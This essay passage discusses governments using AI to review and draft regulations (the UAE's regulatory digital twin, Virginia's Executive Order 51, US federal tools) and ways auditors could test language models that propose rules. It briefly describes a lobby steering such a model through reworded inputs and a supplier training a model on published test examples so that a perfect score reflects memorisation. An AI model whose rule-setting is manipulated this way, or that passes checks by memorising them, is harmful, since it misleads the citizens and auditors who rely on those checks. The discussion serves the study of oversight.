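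In January 2026 the UAE Cabinet's secretariat published a white paper, written with the technology company Presight and the consultancy PwC. Its centrepiece is a "digital twin", a live digital copy of the country's regulations and the data around them. According to *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, the twin would monitor changes in real time, propose amendments and simulate their effect on the economy and society. Simulated citizens would raise the same doubts as simulated taxpayers do.

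The plan has most of the parts of a feedback loop, but a person takes the final step. Middle East AI News describes the amendments as material for Cabinet reviews and decisions. Nandkeolyar, in *UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence at Davos*, reports that the white paper makes AI an assistant and leaves final authority with human judgement. A commentary by the law firm BSA Law, *Smart Legislation with Human Oversight*, interprets the 2025 decision the same way. Each law would therefore still be a fixed rule that people amend more often. How carefully ministers can review the amendments depends on how many they receive. They can read two proposals a month, but at fifty a week they may end up relying on summaries.

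In November 2026, 19 months after the Cabinet's decision, the government was still developing the system, according to Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general (Al Bayan, *مريم الحمادي*, 2026). Meanwhile, the wider programme moved quickly. In April 2026 the Cabinet set a two-year goal of moving half of federal government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks with some autonomy. In June the prime minister approved a new authority for AI and data, though its announced mandate covers government data, standards and services, not the drafting of laws (Mondaq, *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority*).

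Nay's argument from legitimacy gives this plan little support because it depends on citizens having democratically endorsed the law. In the UAE, the country's rulers appoint half the members of the Federal National Council, and the Council's role in legislation is mainly advisory.

### Review and drafting in the United States

In 2022 Cuéllar and Huq described AI as creeping into American state and federal agencies "unheralded and by inches". Since then, some governments have announced their use of it. In July 2025 Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, issued Executive Order 51, which ordered a review of the state's regulations using AI agents. The software scans regulations and guidance for passages that conflict with the underlying statute, duplicate one another or could be shorter.

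The Washington Post reported in the same month that the Department of Government Efficiency had built a tool to identify rules that no statute requires, as part of a proposal to eliminate half of all federal regulations. The housing department had reportedly used it on more than 1,000 regulatory sections in under two weeks. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini model to draft new regulations.

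The output of these tools has no legal force of its own. An official has to adopt any change through the usual procedure for regulations, and a court can set the result aside. The two review tools also compare one text with another and do not measure results, which is the part of the UAE's plan that matters most for a self-adjusting law. A speed limit that matched its statute would pass the review regardless of the number of road deaths.

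### What anyone could still check

Pentland and Mahari's dynamic speed limit leaves out a method for getting from this month's results to next month's rule, which a language model could supply. The statute could still set the goals, the metrics and the range of 70 to 100 km/h, while the model read each month's accident records and proposed the next limit with reasons. Interest in such laws continues at Stanford, where Pentland now works. Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s FutureLaw Explores What Comes Next as AI Reshapes the Law* (2026) lists him as the closing keynote speaker at its conference on 16 April 2026, and the online Stanford Computational Law Report aims to reimagine law as "dynamic, interoperable, and adaptive".

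Such a system would cope better than a formula with some events that nobody planned for. The earlier rainfall model had no data on severe storms, but a language model given the report "the road is under water" could recommend closing the road, because it has learned from ordinary text what floods do. If the statute allowed only speeds from 70 to 100 km/h, an official would still have to order the closure.

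But the public would no longer have the weight, the one figure a journalist could check. A haulage lobby that wanted a language model to set a higher speed limit could ask the ministry to mention commerce first in its summary of the statute's purposes, or to remove two old rulings from the file, and neither change would look like a decision to accept more accidents.

Auditors could recover some of what was lost by testing the model on invented roads. On the road in the earlier highway table, choosing 80 km/h implies a weight of between about 1.04 and 2.7 minutes per accident, and choosing 90 implies between about 0.48 and 1.04. If the model chose 80 in 70 out of 100 rewordings of the question and 90 in the other 30, it would have no settled weight. If a new version chose 90 nearly every time, the supplier would have changed the balance between safety and speed without a vote. Auditors would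 need to run this test before each upgrade, and the statute would have to let them block the upgrade.

Legislators could also enact decided examples along with the rule. The Indian Penal Code of 1860 printed short illustrations after many of its sections, and a rule banning vehicles from a park could likewise state that a mobility scooter may enter but a moped may not. A council that enacted 200 examples could require every new version of a model to decide them all correctly. If the examples were a random sample of real cases, a perfect score would give about 95% confidence that the model got fewer than 1.5% of such cases wrong. But a supplier could train its model on the published examples, and a perfect score would then show only that the model had memorised them. The council could keep some examples secret for testing, but if one of them settled whether an electric scooter is a vehicle,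 riders could be fined under a rule they had no chance to read.
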